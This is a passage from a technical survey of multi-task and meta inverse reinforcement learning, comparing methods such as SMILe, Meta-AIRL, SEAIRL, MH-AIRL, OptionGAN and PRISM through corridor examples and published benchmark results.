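When a context fits several tasks, ρ_exp is a mixture that weights each task by its probability given the context. In the corridor, a context walk that ends on the left comes from a left-seeking expert with probability 99.3%. The ideal policy then goes left 94.3% of the time and right 1.3%. After a context walk that ends on the right, these figures reverse. A context walk that reaches neither end fits both tasks equally well, so the ideal policy splits evenly between the two ends.

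The discriminator D(s, a, C) receives a step (s, a) and a context C. An expert example pairs a step from one of the task's demonstrations with a context from the same task. A policy example pairs the context with a step the policy took when given that context. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL. D does not receive the environment E, because there is no convenient way to represent it, so any information about the dynamics has to come from the demonstrations.

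SMILe has no information term. It relies on the mechanism PEMIRL's reviewer had in mind, in which the discriminator uses the context to detect a policy that ignores it. Grouping the demonstrations by task makes this work because the context and the expert's step always come from the same task, so the discriminator's loss favours an informative code from the start.

Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues train the context encoder only through the discriminator. The policy receives the resulting code as an extra input and has to adapt to it. They reason that the discriminator compares experts with the policy directly, whereas the policy would have to learn what matters in a context from its reward alone. Sharing the code also removes the need for a second encoder.

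AIRL needs fresh trajectories after each policy update, which requires a lot of sampling when there are dozens of tasks. SMILe instead stores steps from current and past policies in a replay buffer for each task and draws its training batches from there. Strictly, each old step should have an importance weight to correct for how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it. These weights are hard to estimate, so Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues leave them out, as earlier single-task work had done. The discriminator therefore compares the experts with a mixture of policies from different points in training, and the link to the objective above is only approximate.

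In a state-only variant, the discriminator receives pairs of successive states (s, s′) instead of (s, a), so it can learn from recordings that don't include the expert's actions. AIRL uses a state-only reward for a different purpose, to make the reward transfer to new dynamics.

### How well SMILe follows a new demonstration

The first test uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and each task is a target speed. The training speeds run from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and the test speeds lie halfway between them. One baseline, meta behavioural cloning, has the same encoder and policy but is trained to predict the expert's actions. The other, Meta-DAgger, also trains on the correct actions an expert provides for states the learner reaches. The table gives the average distance from the target speed.

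| Training demonstrations per task | Meta behavioural cloning | SMILe | SMILe, state-only | Meta-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, every 20th step | 0.931 | 0.181 | 0.186 | – |
| 16, every 20th step | 0.643 | 0.125 | 0.113 | – |
| 64, every 20th step | 0.468 | 0.102 | 0.121 | – |
| 64, all steps | 0.340 | 0.118 | 0.138 | 0.082 |

Cloning from four demonstrations did worse than a runner that ignored the demonstration and always ran at 1.5, which would miss the target speed by 0.75 on average. SMILe clearly infers the target speed from the context. But a runner that picked the nearest training speed and held it exactly would miss by only 0.05, so the test doesn't require a model to go beyond the tasks it trained on. Meta-DAgger was the most accurate, but it needs an expert to answer questions throughout training.

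In the second test, a simulated ant has to reach a point on a circle of radius 2. The 32 training goals lie around the circle, with 16 test goals in between, and the context is a single trajectory. SMILe's ant came close to most of the test goals, with or without the expert's actions. Meta-DAgger did about as well, but the ant trained by behavioral cloning barely got near most of the test goals.

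The third test varies the physics of a simulated walker but keeps its goal fixed, with 50 environments for training and 25 for testing. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues scored each method on a scale where 0 is a policy trained only on the unmodified walker and 1 is an expert trained for each environment. SMILe scored 0.71 and its state-only variant 0.74, compared with 0.28 for Meta-DAgger and −0.40 for cloning. One demonstration therefore contains usable information about the dynamics. Like the bioreactor result in the previous section, this result does not show whether the method can infer different goals.

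In the published NeurIPS (2019) reviews, one reviewer summed up SMILe as "AIRL with conditioning" and asked for tests of extrapolation. Another said the paper lacked a comparison with existing meta-IRL methods.

### A policy, or a reward?

Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues write that adversarial methods such as GAIL recover only a policy, and that "imitation learning" would be a more accurate name for them. This also applies to SMILe. Its objective is defined only in terms of behaviour, and its discriminator is a general one, without the formula that separates f from π in AIRL. Once the policy matches the experts in every context, the discriminator is therefore flat, as in GAIL, and contains no reward. All the SMILe results above come from running the meta-trained policy on a new context, and none from training a new agent on a learned reward. This limitation comes from SMILe's design rather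 than from grouping the demonstrations, since AIRL's formula could take C as an input just as it takes m in PEMIRL.

*Generalize and Guide* uses task labels to train a discriminator that serves as a reward on the new task. It adds negative examples that pair an expert's step with a demonstration of a different task, which only labelled data can supply. In the corridor, an expert's step to the right would be a negative example when paired with a demonstration of walking left. The discriminator must therefore learn to tell tasks apart, as well as to tell experts from a clumsy policy. The policy practises only in the new task's environment. Its reward also includes a term for moving closer to states that the expert visited.

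This method averaged 81.2% success on nine navigation and manipulation tasks, compared with 26.1% for AIRL trained on the demonstrations of all tasks. An earlier method, DVD, trains a similar discriminator on demonstrations alone and then freezes it. DVD averaged 14.6% because the policy learned to exploit the frozen reward. Task labels don't make up for the lack of adversarial training, in which the discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest attempts.

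### Learning where to start

The gradient-based strategy grew out of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a general method for finding parameters that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to maximum-entropy IRL. They split each training task's demonstrations into two sets. Let L_i be the IRL loss on task i, which is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations. An inner step adapts the shared starting parameters θ to the first set:

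θ_i = θ − α × gradient of L_i(θ) on the first set

An outer step then changes θ to reduce the loss of the adapted parameters on the second set, summed over tasks. The outer gradient passes through the inner step, so it measures how changing the starting point would alter the result of fine-tuning.

The inner gradient step raises the reward of states that the demonstrations visit more often than the current optimal policy does, and lowers the reward of states they visit less often. In the corridor, the shared reward is 4.31 points at both ends. If the step changes only those two values, a step of size 3 after one demonstration that ends on the left raises the left end to 5.88 and lowers the right end to 2.88. An agent trained on the adapted reward reaches the left end 93.5% of the time, close to the expert's 94.9%. The averaged reward is therefore a good starting point here, even though it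 is useless as a final answer.

Xu and colleagues found that when the reward is a neural network that reads images, pretraining on the average gradient of all tasks gives worse results after fine-tuning than starting from random parameters. They tested this in SpriteWorld, where each map has one goal object and two obstacles on terrain that the agent prefers to varying degrees. The learner gets a few demonstrations on one map and must produce a reward that still works after the objects have moved. With few demonstrations, networks initialized with MAML did better than both the pretrained and the randomly initialized networks, even for objects absent from training. With 20 or more demonstrations, networks trained from scratch caught up.

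A harder test used simulated houses, where an agent had to walk to a target or pick up an object and carry it somewhere. The learner had five demonstrations of each new task.

| Starting point of the reward network | New tasks in familiar houses | Tasks in new houses |
|---|---|---|
| MAML, before fine-tuning | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| Average gradient, fine-tuned | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| Random, fine-tuned | 65.4% | 76.5% |
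| MAML, fine-tuned | 77.3% | 82.6% |

These figures are success rates of the optimal policy for the learned reward, so they measure the quality of the reward itself. Most of the gain was on the carrying tasks.

Xu and colleagues also compared the two strategies in SpriteWorld by building a network that takes the demonstration as an extra input. It fitted the original maps well but did poorly on the rearranged ones until it had at least ten demonstrations. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) gives a general reason to expect this. Fine-tuning on an unfamiliar task still uses ordinary gradient descent, which is a sensible way to learn, whereas nothing guarantees that an encoder's output is sensible. The comparison is only one experiment, and its conditional network lacked SMILe's adversarial training.

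*One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies this approach to language models, using MAML to train reward models that adapt to an individual user from a few examples of feedback. Each user is treated as a task.

Xu and colleagues' algorithm requires known dynamics and must solve the planning problem for every reward it tries, which limits it to environments with a manageable number of states. AIRL was designed to avoid both requirements, so the natural next step was to use it in the inner loop.

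### Meta-AIRL

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this at about the same time as Xu and colleagues' work. Differentiating through many rounds of adversarial training would be very expensive, so they replaced MAML with Reptile, a simpler algorithm that Nichol and colleagues had just published. Meta-AIRL repeats three steps:

1. Pick a task i and its demonstrations.
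2. Starting from the shared reward parameters θ, run N steps of AIRL on that task to get θ_i.
3. Move the shared parameters part of the way towards the result: θ ← θ + ε(θ_i − θ).

On a new task, AIRL starts from θ instead of from random parameters.

Reptile looks like plain averaging over tasks, and with N = 1 and ordinary gradient descent that is what it amounts to. Nichol and colleagues show why more inner steps make a difference. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the loss on two batches from the same task, both taken at the starting point, and let α be the size of the inner steps. The second step starts from a point that the first has already moved, so the average sum of the two gradients that Reptile follows is approximately

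2 × gradient of the average loss − (α/2) × gradient of the average of g₁ · g₂

Gradient descent on this expression lowers the average loss and raises g₁ · g₂. When that product is large, a step that helps on one batch also helps on the other, so the model can adapt to a new task with little data.

Their example is a network that learns sine waves with random heights and offsets. The average of all these waves is zero everywhere, so training on the average loss teaches the network to output zero. Reptile's starting network also outputs roughly zero, but after fine-tuning on ten points it closely follows the whole wave. Many sets of parameters give the same output before fine-tuning but differ in how quickly they adapt. This would also explain why average-gradient pretraining failed in SpriteWorld but works in the corridor, where the reward is a short table with no hidden features to learn.

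AIRL also trains a policy, and Reptile's rule doesn't specify what to do with it when the task changes. Gleave and Habryka tried two approaches. One starts each task with a randomly initialised policy, which is simple but needs an environment where a random agent can reach most states. The other keeps a separate policy for each task and resumes training it when the task comes up again. That policy is competent, but the reward network has changed since it was last trained, so they recommend training on small batches of tasks to shorten the time between returns to each task.

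### Success in a gridworld, failure on a hill

Gleave and Habryka also developed a non-adversarial method, which gave their best results. It fits a separate set of reward weights w_i to each task and penalises distance from the average weights w̄ of all tasks:

maximise log-probability of task i's demonstrations − (λ/2) × ‖w_i − w̄‖²

They tested it on a 9-by-9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver, where a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. Reward A favours silver, reward B favours gold, and reward A+B favours both. The learner had 1,000 trajectories for two of these rewards and between 1 and 100 for the third. It wasn't given the contents of the cells and had to learn a value for each one separately.

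With two trajectories of the third task, all five runs produced a reward whose optimal policy was nearly as good as the expert's. In the best run, one trajectory was enough. IRL on the third task alone needed at least 50 trajectories, and some of its runs still had negative returns after 100. Pooling all the trajectories under one reward worked for A+B, because what is good for A or B is also good for A+B. On A and B themselves, it never produced a positive return. A penalty strength of λ = 0.1 was best. Values ten times larger or smaller gave erratic results with few trajectories, but all three settings were close to optimal by 20 trajectories.

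The result shows how much related tasks can help, but under favourable conditions. The map never changes, the dynamics are known, and the tasks differ only in the value of two kinds of cell.

For Meta-AIRL, Gleave and Habryka modified mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley. In their version there is a hill on each side with a flag on top. Touching the goal flag earns 100 points, touching the decoy costs 100, and either ends the episode. They set up two cases:

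| Case | What distinguishes the tasks | Where the goal is within one task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Goal on the left, or goal on the right | Always on the same side | AIRL and Meta-AIRL both near-optimal |
| Variable | Blue flag is the goal, or red flag is the goal | On a random side in each episode | AIRL unreliable even with 100 trajectories, and Meta-AIRL failed |

Meta-learning shows no benefit in either case. When the side is fixed, ordinary AIRL already learns from a handful of trajectories, so a better starting point adds little. When the side varies, AIRL makes no steady progress in the inner loop, so Reptile has nothing useful to average.

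### Would a task variable prevent the failure?

Gleave and Habryka conjecture that the failure is related to mode collapse, a well-known problem in generative adversarial networks where the generator produces only some of the kinds of examples in its training data. The expert's behaviour in the variable case has two modes, driving left and driving right, and a collapsed policy would keep only one of them.

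Work on imitation gives the idea some support. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, lists demonstrations with several modes as a key weakness of GAIL and describes InfoGAIL's latent code as the remedy. AIRL's objective amounts to KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_exp), according to Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues. This "reverse" form averages over the policy's own behaviour, so it mainly penalises the policy for doing things the expert doesn't. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) recommends the reverse form for that reason. If an expert sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right, a car that has learned one of the two gets past safely, but one that has learned a blend may hit the obstacle.

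In mountain car, the state includes the positions of both flags, so a policy has the information it needs to choose the correct side in every episode. This weakens the conjecture. A car that always drives left runs into the decoy in half of its episodes, and the reverse divergence penalises this heavily because the expert almost never does it. If the policy collapsed, the cause must be the training process rather than the objective. For example, the network may not yet have learned to use the flag positions. Gleave and Habryka didn't test their explanation, but they suggested borrowing methods that stabilise generative adversarial networks, such as training the generator to account for several of the discriminator's future updates.

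A task variable fully resolves the corridor problem, where "left" and "right" are different tasks. It would also resolve the fixed case if someone pooled its demonstrations. In the variable case, the tasks are "blue" and "red". An expert whose task is "blue" drives left in half the episodes and right in the other half, so both modes remain when m is set to "blue".

A code that changed with each episode could separate the two modes, as InfoGAIL's code separates overtaking on the left from overtaking on the right. But a reward for the code "left" would send the car left wherever the blue flag was. The code would describe the route in one recording and lose the preference for blue that the reward is meant to capture.

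One of SMILe's experiments has the same structure as the variable case but had better results. A simulated ant sees two points in four-dimensional space, one from each side of a plane that defines the task. It must walk to one target if the first point belongs to the positive class and to the other if it doesn't. The context is one to eight demonstrations, and the correct target changes from episode to episode within a task. Always choosing the same target would be right half the time, and the cloned policy scored 50%. SMILe scored 68%, or 65% without the expert's actions.

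Adversarial training with a context can therefore preserve two modes within one task, at least to some extent. It is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the method, since a few examples don't determine a plane in four dimensions. A NeurIPS reviewer suggested comparing the method with a simple linear classifier trained on the same examples, which would have helped answer this. The experiment also had 64 training tasks, compared with two in mountain car, and it tested a policy rather than a reward.

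### When the reward works only for the policy it grew up with

Gleave and Habryka report a second failure, unrelated to modes. When they trained new policies from random parameters on the rewards AIRL had learned, most failed, even where the policy trained alongside the reward did well. They attribute this to the reward network overfitting to the policy it trains with, which is close to Fu and colleagues' explanation for late-training rewards.

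Later work found the problem to be widespread. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) showed that rewards from modern adversarial methods consistently fail to train expert-level agents from scratch, even in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024), which builds on AIRL, also warns that training a new agent on the learned reward is not guaranteed to succeed. Sapora and colleagues trace the problem to the training schedule. Older IRL methods solved the whole reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward, so the final reward had already trained an agent successfully, whereas AIRL improves the policy only slightly between reward updates. Xu and colleagues' algorithm is of the older kind, which fits with how well its rewards did when a planner optimised them from scratch.

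McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found the same failure in rewards learned from preferences between pairs of trajectories. In HalfCheetah, training the original policy for longer improved that policy but worsened new policies trained from scratch on the learned reward. They suspect that the better policy supplied mostly high-scoring trajectories, so the reward model's training data included few examples of the poor behaviour that new policies start with.

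Averaging several reward networks helped in one of their small test environments. Sapora and colleagues improved retraining by combining averaging with a more stable loss and occasional random resets of the policy. Meta-AIRL's random-policy version includes a similar reset because it starts every task with a novice. A task variable or labels alone wouldn't help, because the failure already occurs with a single task.

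Gleave and Habryka thought meta-learning the policy together with the reward might improve performance. Wang, Li and Chan (2021), in *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, meta-learned both by applying Reptile's update to the discriminator and the policy at the same time. Their task is changing lanes in simulated traffic, where the car chooses a gap and decides when to move. They trained on 3,000 demonstrations each of conservative and neutral driving, then adapted to aggressive driving using 5 to 50 demonstrations and ten rounds of updates.

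With about ten demonstrations, the adapted policy changed lanes successfully in most of its 300 test episodes. The next table compares its driving with the expert's. Each figure is the distance between two histograms, so lower is better.

| Quantity | Meta-learned start | Pretrained on both styles | AIRL from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Maximum speed | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
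| Minimum acceleration | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Minimum speed | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Aggressive driving is more extreme than either training style, so generalising to it is harder than generalising to SMILe's intermediate speeds. However, there was only one test task, and a program generated all the demonstrations. The meta-learned start also beat ordinary pretraining on every measure, in line with Xu and colleagues' results. But Wang and colleagues adapted the policy and the discriminator together and measured only the policy's driving. They did not train a fresh policy on the adapted reward, the test Meta-AIRL had failed.

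## What if intentions change within a demonstration or their number is unknown?

PEMIRL, SMILe and Meta-AIRL assume that each demonstration serves one task from beginning to end, but many recordings contain several. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) gives the example of a recording in which a remotely controlled robot arm reaches for an object, grasps it and places it elsewhere. Lowering the hand is correct while the arm is reaching for a block on a table, but wrong once the arm has to lift the block.

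### Why one task variable is not enough

In the earlier corridor example, the walker starts in the middle, fetches a key from the left end and carries it to the right end. On the shortest route, the walker leaves both the middle cell and the cell to its left twice, once in each direction. A policy that depends only on the current cell must use the same action probabilities on both visits. If it copies the expert's frequencies, it goes left or right with equal probability in these two cells and reaches the right end without the key in two episodes out of three.

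A task variable m doesn't help, because every recording has the same task, so m has the same value on both visits. A sub-task variable c solves the problem by switching from "fetch" to "carry" at the left end. But c is unnecessary if the state already contains the missing information, for example from a sensor that detects whether the walker is holding the key.

The learner must now infer a sequence of values c₁, c₂ and so on. With three sub-tasks and 50 steps, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible sequences, so most methods infer the values one step at a time. An agent also needs to know its current sub-task before it has seen the rest of the episode. Directed-Info GAIL (DIGAIL), a 2018 imitation method, therefore uses directed information, a form of mutual information that counts only the information about cₜ contained in the trajectory up to step t. Like GAIL, it produces a policy but no reusable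 reward.

### SEAIRL

Yoo and Seo (2022), in *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined DIGAIL's approach to sub-tasks with AIRL's discriminator. Their method, SEAIRL, gives the reward a sub-task input:

f(s, a, s′, c, c′) = r(s, a, c) + γh(s′, c′) − h(s, c)

An inference network Q estimates the current sub-task from the current state, the previous action and the previous sub-task. Yoo and Seo pretrain Q on the expert recordings as part of a variational autoencoder. Q assigns a code to each step, and a policy has to reproduce the expert's action from the state and the code, which is easier when the code helps predict that action. Q then stays fixed while the other networks train, so adversarial training can't correct it if it has divided the recordings badly. Yoo and Seo list training Q together with the other networks as future work.

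The potential h comes from an earlier single-task method called empowered AIRL (EAIRL). Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action affects the next state. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between action and next state over all ways of choosing actions. In the middle of the corridor, "left", "right" and "stay" lead to three different cells, so the empowerment is log 3, or 1.10. At the left end, "left" and "stay" have the same effect, so the empowerment is log 2, or 0.69.

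To estimate empowerment in a robot, SEAIRL trains an inverse model, a network that guesses which action led from s to s′ during sub-task c. It then fits h so that

log π(a|s, c) + h(s, c) ≈ log of the inverse model's probability for a

The remaining mismatch also penalizes the policy, which is meant to keep it from overfitting to the demonstrations. A state's empowerment is by definition the same for every sub-task, because the sub-task doesn't affect the dynamics. The fitted h can still differ between sub-tasks because it depends on the policy, which varies with the sub-task.

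Tying h to empowerment affects the meaning of r. In AIRL, the discriminator trains both r and h, and under the recovery theorem's conditions h becomes the expert's value function. SEAIRL's discriminator trains only r, so r must make up the difference between empowerment and value. Even a perfectly trained r would generally be a shaped version of the true reward. It is a separate question whether this shaping is harmless when c changes between steps.

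### Where the sub-task variable helps

Yoo and Seo tested SEAIRL on simulated robots. Hopper jumps on one leg, and Walker lifts and sets down its two feet in turn. In Fetch, an arm grasps a randomly placed block, lifts it and takes it to a randomly placed goal. MT10 is a set of ten manipulation scenarios, each with 50 random placements of the object and the goal.

| Method | Hopper, return | Walker, return | Fetch, return | Fetch, success | MT10, success |
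|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 3,605 | 7,128 | −7.65 | 46% | 14% |
| DIGAIL | 3,632 | 7,263 | −6.13 | 73% | 46% |
| EAIRL | 3,616 | 7,339 | −3.67 | 82% | 43% |
| SEAIRL | 3,631 | 7,213 | −3.31 | 97% | 82% |

SEAIRL had no advantage on Hopper or Walker, probably because the positions and speeds of the joints already show which part of the stride the robot is in, so c adds little. In Fetch, SEAIRL succeeded more often than EAIRL, but their average returns differed by much less than the variation between episodes. The clearest gain was on MT10, where SEAIRL nearly doubled the success rate of the best earlier method. GAIL tended to learn only one of the ten scenarios.

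Yoo and Seo attribute part of this gain to the scale of the rewards. In MT10, the rewards learned for the three sub-tasks differed widely in size without the empowerment term but were comparable with it.

In the last test, ML5, the agent learns from demonstrations of five scenarios and then has to adapt to five others that combine the same sub-tasks differently. SEAIRL succeeded in 98% of episodes, compared with 72% for the best earlier method and 20% for GAIL. The adapted policy reuses skills from the first five scenarios as well as the learned reward, so the success rate doesn't show how much the reward contributed. Yoo and Seo did not compare any learned reward with the true one.

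### MH-AIRL

SEAIRL has no separate variable for the task as a whole. Chen and colleagues' hierarchical method, MH-AIRL, has both a task variable m and a skill variable c. Its policy works on two levels at every step:

1. The high-level policy looks at the state, the previous skill and the task, and chooses the next skill c′.
2. The low-level policy looks at the state, the skill c′ and the task, and chooses the action a.

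The high-level policy compares the state with a learned description of each skill. It tends to keep the previous skill while that skill still fits, so the method needs no separate rule for when a skill ends.

To apply AIRL, Chen and colleagues treat (s, c) as an extended state and (c′, a) as an extended action. The probability of an extended action is the product of the two policies' probabilities. For example, if an arm has just reached a block, and the high-level policy switches to "grasp" with probability 0.9 and the low-level policy then closes the gripper with probability 0.8, the extended action has probability 0.72. The discriminator uses the same formula with this product in place of π(a|s), so it can penalise a policy for switching skills at the wrong moment as well as for making the wrong movement.

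Two information terms keep the policy from ignoring its codes. The one for m is mutual information, as in PEMIRL. The one for c is directed information, and its lower bound at each step has two parts:

log-probability that a network assigns to the chosen skill, given the trajectory so far + entropy of the high-level policy

The first part rewards skills that a network can recognise from the behaviour, and the second rewards variety in the choice of skills. If the policy picks one of two skills at random, and the network is 95% confident in its guess and right that often, the step contributes about 0.49. The contribution is zero if the policy always picks the same skill or if its behaviour doesn't depend on the skill.

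### Learning from recordings without labels

The discriminator needs a task and a skill sequence for every expert recording, but the recordings contain only states and actions. Chen and colleagues fill in the missing labels with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method that alternates between guessing hidden variables and fitting a model to the guesses. Each round of training goes through these steps:

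1. Draw values of m from a known distribution and run the two-level policy with them.
2. Train the inference networks to recover m and c from these trajectories, for which the true codes are known.
3. Use the inference networks to guess m and c for the expert recordings.
4. Train the discriminator to separate the experts' extended steps from the policy's, treating the guesses as labels.
5. Train both levels of the policy on the discriminator's reward and the two information terms.

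Chen and colleagues prove that this loop raises a lower bound on the likelihood of the unlabelled recordings. The proof assumes that the inference networks match the true probabilities of the codes under the current model, but real networks only approximate them. The distribution of m must also be known in advance, whereas PEMIRL estimates it from the demonstrations.

The method trains five networks together. After careful tuning, Chen and colleagues settled on three policy updates and ten inference-network updates for each discriminator update. They used the same settings for all their tasks.

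### How well the two-level policy works

Each of the four test environments has several stages. The half-cheetah must reach half its target speed, stop and then reach the full speed. The walker also changes speed in stages, and its mass varies between tasks. The ant has to walk to its goal along the two axes in a set order. In Kitchen, a robot arm performs four operations in sequence, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. The 24 Kitchen tasks differ in the sequence, and their demonstrations come from people. The agent's state includes the task code but not the goal or the list of stages.

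| Method | Half-cheetah | Walker | Ant | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 376.55 | 399.95 | 1,593.17 | 400.00 |
| MH-AIRL | 292.79 | 357.59 | 1,530.82 | 352.59 |
| MH-AIRL with GAIL in place of AIRL | 211.32 | 268.92 | 1,064.78 | 212.13 |
| MH-AIRL without the task variable | 126.85 | 225.48 | 533.80 | 83.97 |
| Option-GAIL | −44.89 | 132.01 | 383.05 | 204.73 |
| DIGAIL | 56.77 | 225.22 | 328.06 | 131.79 |

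Removing the task variable lowers the average return most in every environment, because the policy then learns an average of the tasks. Replacing AIRL with GAIL lowers the average return by 25% to 40%. But AIRL is not better in every combination. In Kitchen, Option-GAIL and DIGAIL, which are skill-based methods built on GAIL with no task variable, both had higher average returns than MH-AIRL without its task variable.

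None of these versions removes the skills, so the evidence that skills help comes from a comparison with PEMIRL, SMILe and the gradient-based imitation method MAML-IL, none of which has a skill variable. MH-AIRL earned the highest return in all four environments, with the largest margins in Ant and Kitchen. MAML-IL did worse on the harder tasks even though it received demonstrations of each test task. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the skills, because the methods also differ in architecture and training.

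The skills MH-AIRL learned make sense. The half-cheetah used one to speed up and another to slow down. In a simpler environment, where a point agent learned from demonstrations of 100 goals, MH-AIRL found four skills, one for each direction of movement. The walker's low-level policy also needed the task code, because a heavier body requires different movements to achieve the same thing.

### A better policy, but an untested reward

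These results compare policies, so they provide little evidence about which method learns the better reward. At test time, MH-AIRL, PEMIRL and SMILe ran their trained policies with the code of the new task, which they were given directly and didn't have to infer from a demonstration. The comparison didn't include training a new agent on an inferred reward, which Yu and colleagues had done with PEMIRL.

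Chen and colleagues also reused the four direction skills in two new mazes. An agent that started with these skills learned to reach distant goals much faster than agents without them. But the experimenters supplied the reward for reaching the goal, so this test shows that the low-level policy transfers, not whether the learned reward does.

Chen and colleagues support the reward only with a theoretical argument. They split the reward into r(s, c, m) and a shaping term, as in AIRL, and argue that the recovery theorem still holds if (s, c) replaces s in the proof. This requires deterministic dynamics and a true reward that depends only on the extended state. To use such a reward, a new agent would need its own skill variable, with values that mean the same as they did in training.

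### Switching between separate rewards

Another approach learns a small set of separate rewards and infers which one applies at each step. Henderson, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *OptionGAN*, did this with an adversarial method. Several discriminators each provide a reward r_c(s), and a gating network g(c|s) decides how much weight each one gets in state s:

R(s) = sum over c of g(c|s) × r_c(s)

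The same gate chooses between several policies, so each policy trains with its own reward. Because the method compares only states, it can learn from recordings that don't include actions.

Training could easily produce a gate that blends all the rewards everywhere. To prevent this, Henderson and colleagues average the losses of the separate discriminators instead of taking the loss of their average output. They explain the effect using squared errors. Suppose the correct output is 1, two discriminators give 0.9 and 0.3, and the gate weights them equally. Their losses are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. The first loss is below the average, so training shifts the gate towards that discriminator. Over time, each discriminator specialises in part of the state space. Further penalties encourage the use of all the discriminators and discourage similar outputs between them.

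Henderson and colleagues wanted to transfer behaviour to new surroundings, for example by learning to walk on the moon from recordings of people walking on Earth. In simulated locomotion, OptionGAN beat a single reward and policy in most tests, particularly when the agent was in an unfamiliar environment. But its discriminators have the same form as GAIL's, so their output becomes constant if the policy matches the experts.

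The gate also has no memory, so in the corridor with the key it gives the same weights on both visits to the middle cell and can't distinguish "fetch" from "carry". OptionGAN works when different rewards apply in different states, but not when they apply in the same state at different times.

### Intentions that depend on the past

Sheng and colleagues solve this problem with PRISM, a non-adversarial method in which a recurrent network reads the recording step by step and keeps a running summary. At each step, the network outputs a probability for each intention, and PRISM multiplies it by the probability of the expert's action under that intention. Suppose the network gives "reach" a probability of 70% and "grasp" 30%, and the gripper then closes. If this action has a probability of 5% under "reach" and 80% under "grasp", the probability of "grasp" rises to 87%. PRISM then fits each intention's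 reward to the steps, weighting each step by the probability of that intention.

Earlier methods of this kind have limited memory. In one, the next intention depends only on the current one. Another adds a window of past positions to the state, but in a maze with 127 positions, a window of two positions produces 16,129 states.

Sheng and colleagues tested memory in a gridworld where the expert heads for a goal but may give up after running into barriers. Each collision raises the probability of giving up by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. PRISM's estimate of the intention followed the hidden number of collisions. PRISM had a smaller value error on the "give up" reward than the method without long-term memory (5.60 versus 6.12), but on the "goal" reward it had a larger error than a method that fits one reward to everything (2.40 versus 2.06).

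In a more realistic test, PRISM divided unlabelled recordings of remotely controlled robot arms into four phases, which the researchers named approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle. The boundaries were consistent across objects and settings. The test shows that the phases are recognisable, but it cannot confirm that the rewards are correct because the true rewards are unknown. PRISM also needs a model of the dynamics and a table of states, so Sheng and colleagues had to reduce the camera images to 2,048 states and the movements to 32 actions, which loses detail that fine manipulation requires.

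The researchers also had to choose the number of intentions. The fit to unseen recordings kept improving from two intentions to six, the most they tried, but they presented four because the phases became very short and hard to name with five or more.

### Letting the data set the number of intentions

Some methods infer the number of intentions K, usually by assuming that each recording has only one. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Chinese restaurant process, named after customers who prefer to sit at crowded tables but sometimes start a new one. Suppose there are M recordings, and M_k of the others already belong to intention k. Before the method looks at the remaining recording, the probabilities are

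existing intention k: M_k / (M − 1 + α)

new intention: α / (M − 1 + α)

The concentration parameter α sets how readily the process creates new intentions. Suppose six corridor walks belong to "left" and three to "right". With α = 1, a tenth walk has a 60% probability of being assigned to "left", 30% to "right" and 10% to a new intention.

The method then multiplies each probability by how likely the walk is under that intention. In this example, "left" and "right" have the 5-point rewards from the first corridor example. If the new intention starts with a reward of zero everywhere, all nine possible walks are equally likely under it.

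| Tenth walk | "Left" | "Right" | New intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet seen | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Ends at the right end | 1.3% | 95.0% | 3.7% |
| Stays in the middle | 22.7% | 11.4% | 65.9% |

A walk to the right end almost certainly joins the existing group. A walk that stays in the middle probably starts a new one, because neither existing reward explains it well. With α = 0.1, however, the probability that this walk starts a new group falls to 16%.

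Bighashdel and colleagues draw an assignment at random from these probabilities, update the rewards, and go through all the recordings repeatedly, deleting any intention left with no recordings. The rewards share a neural network that extracts features, and each intention has its own weights on those features, so recordings of one intention can help the method learn features that another needs.

In grid environments with three intentions, this adaptive method produced better policies than two earlier methods, both before and after the researchers rearranged the environment. They also varied the true number of intentions from one to six and compared the method with versions that fixed K at 2 or 5. The fixed versions performed worse whenever K was too low or too high, while the adaptive method was less sensitive to the true number. The user still has to choose α. Values between 0.5 and 1 worked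 best, while lower values produced too few intentions and higher ones too many.

*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) combines clustering and reward learning in a single optimisation. Within each cluster, it finds the maximum-entropy distribution that matches the demonstrations. Across clusters, it minimises the entropy of the cluster sizes, which favours fewer clusters. One cluster has an entropy of zero, a 90–10 split 0.33 and a 50–50 split 0.69, so a split has to improve the rest of the objective enough to offset the added entropy.

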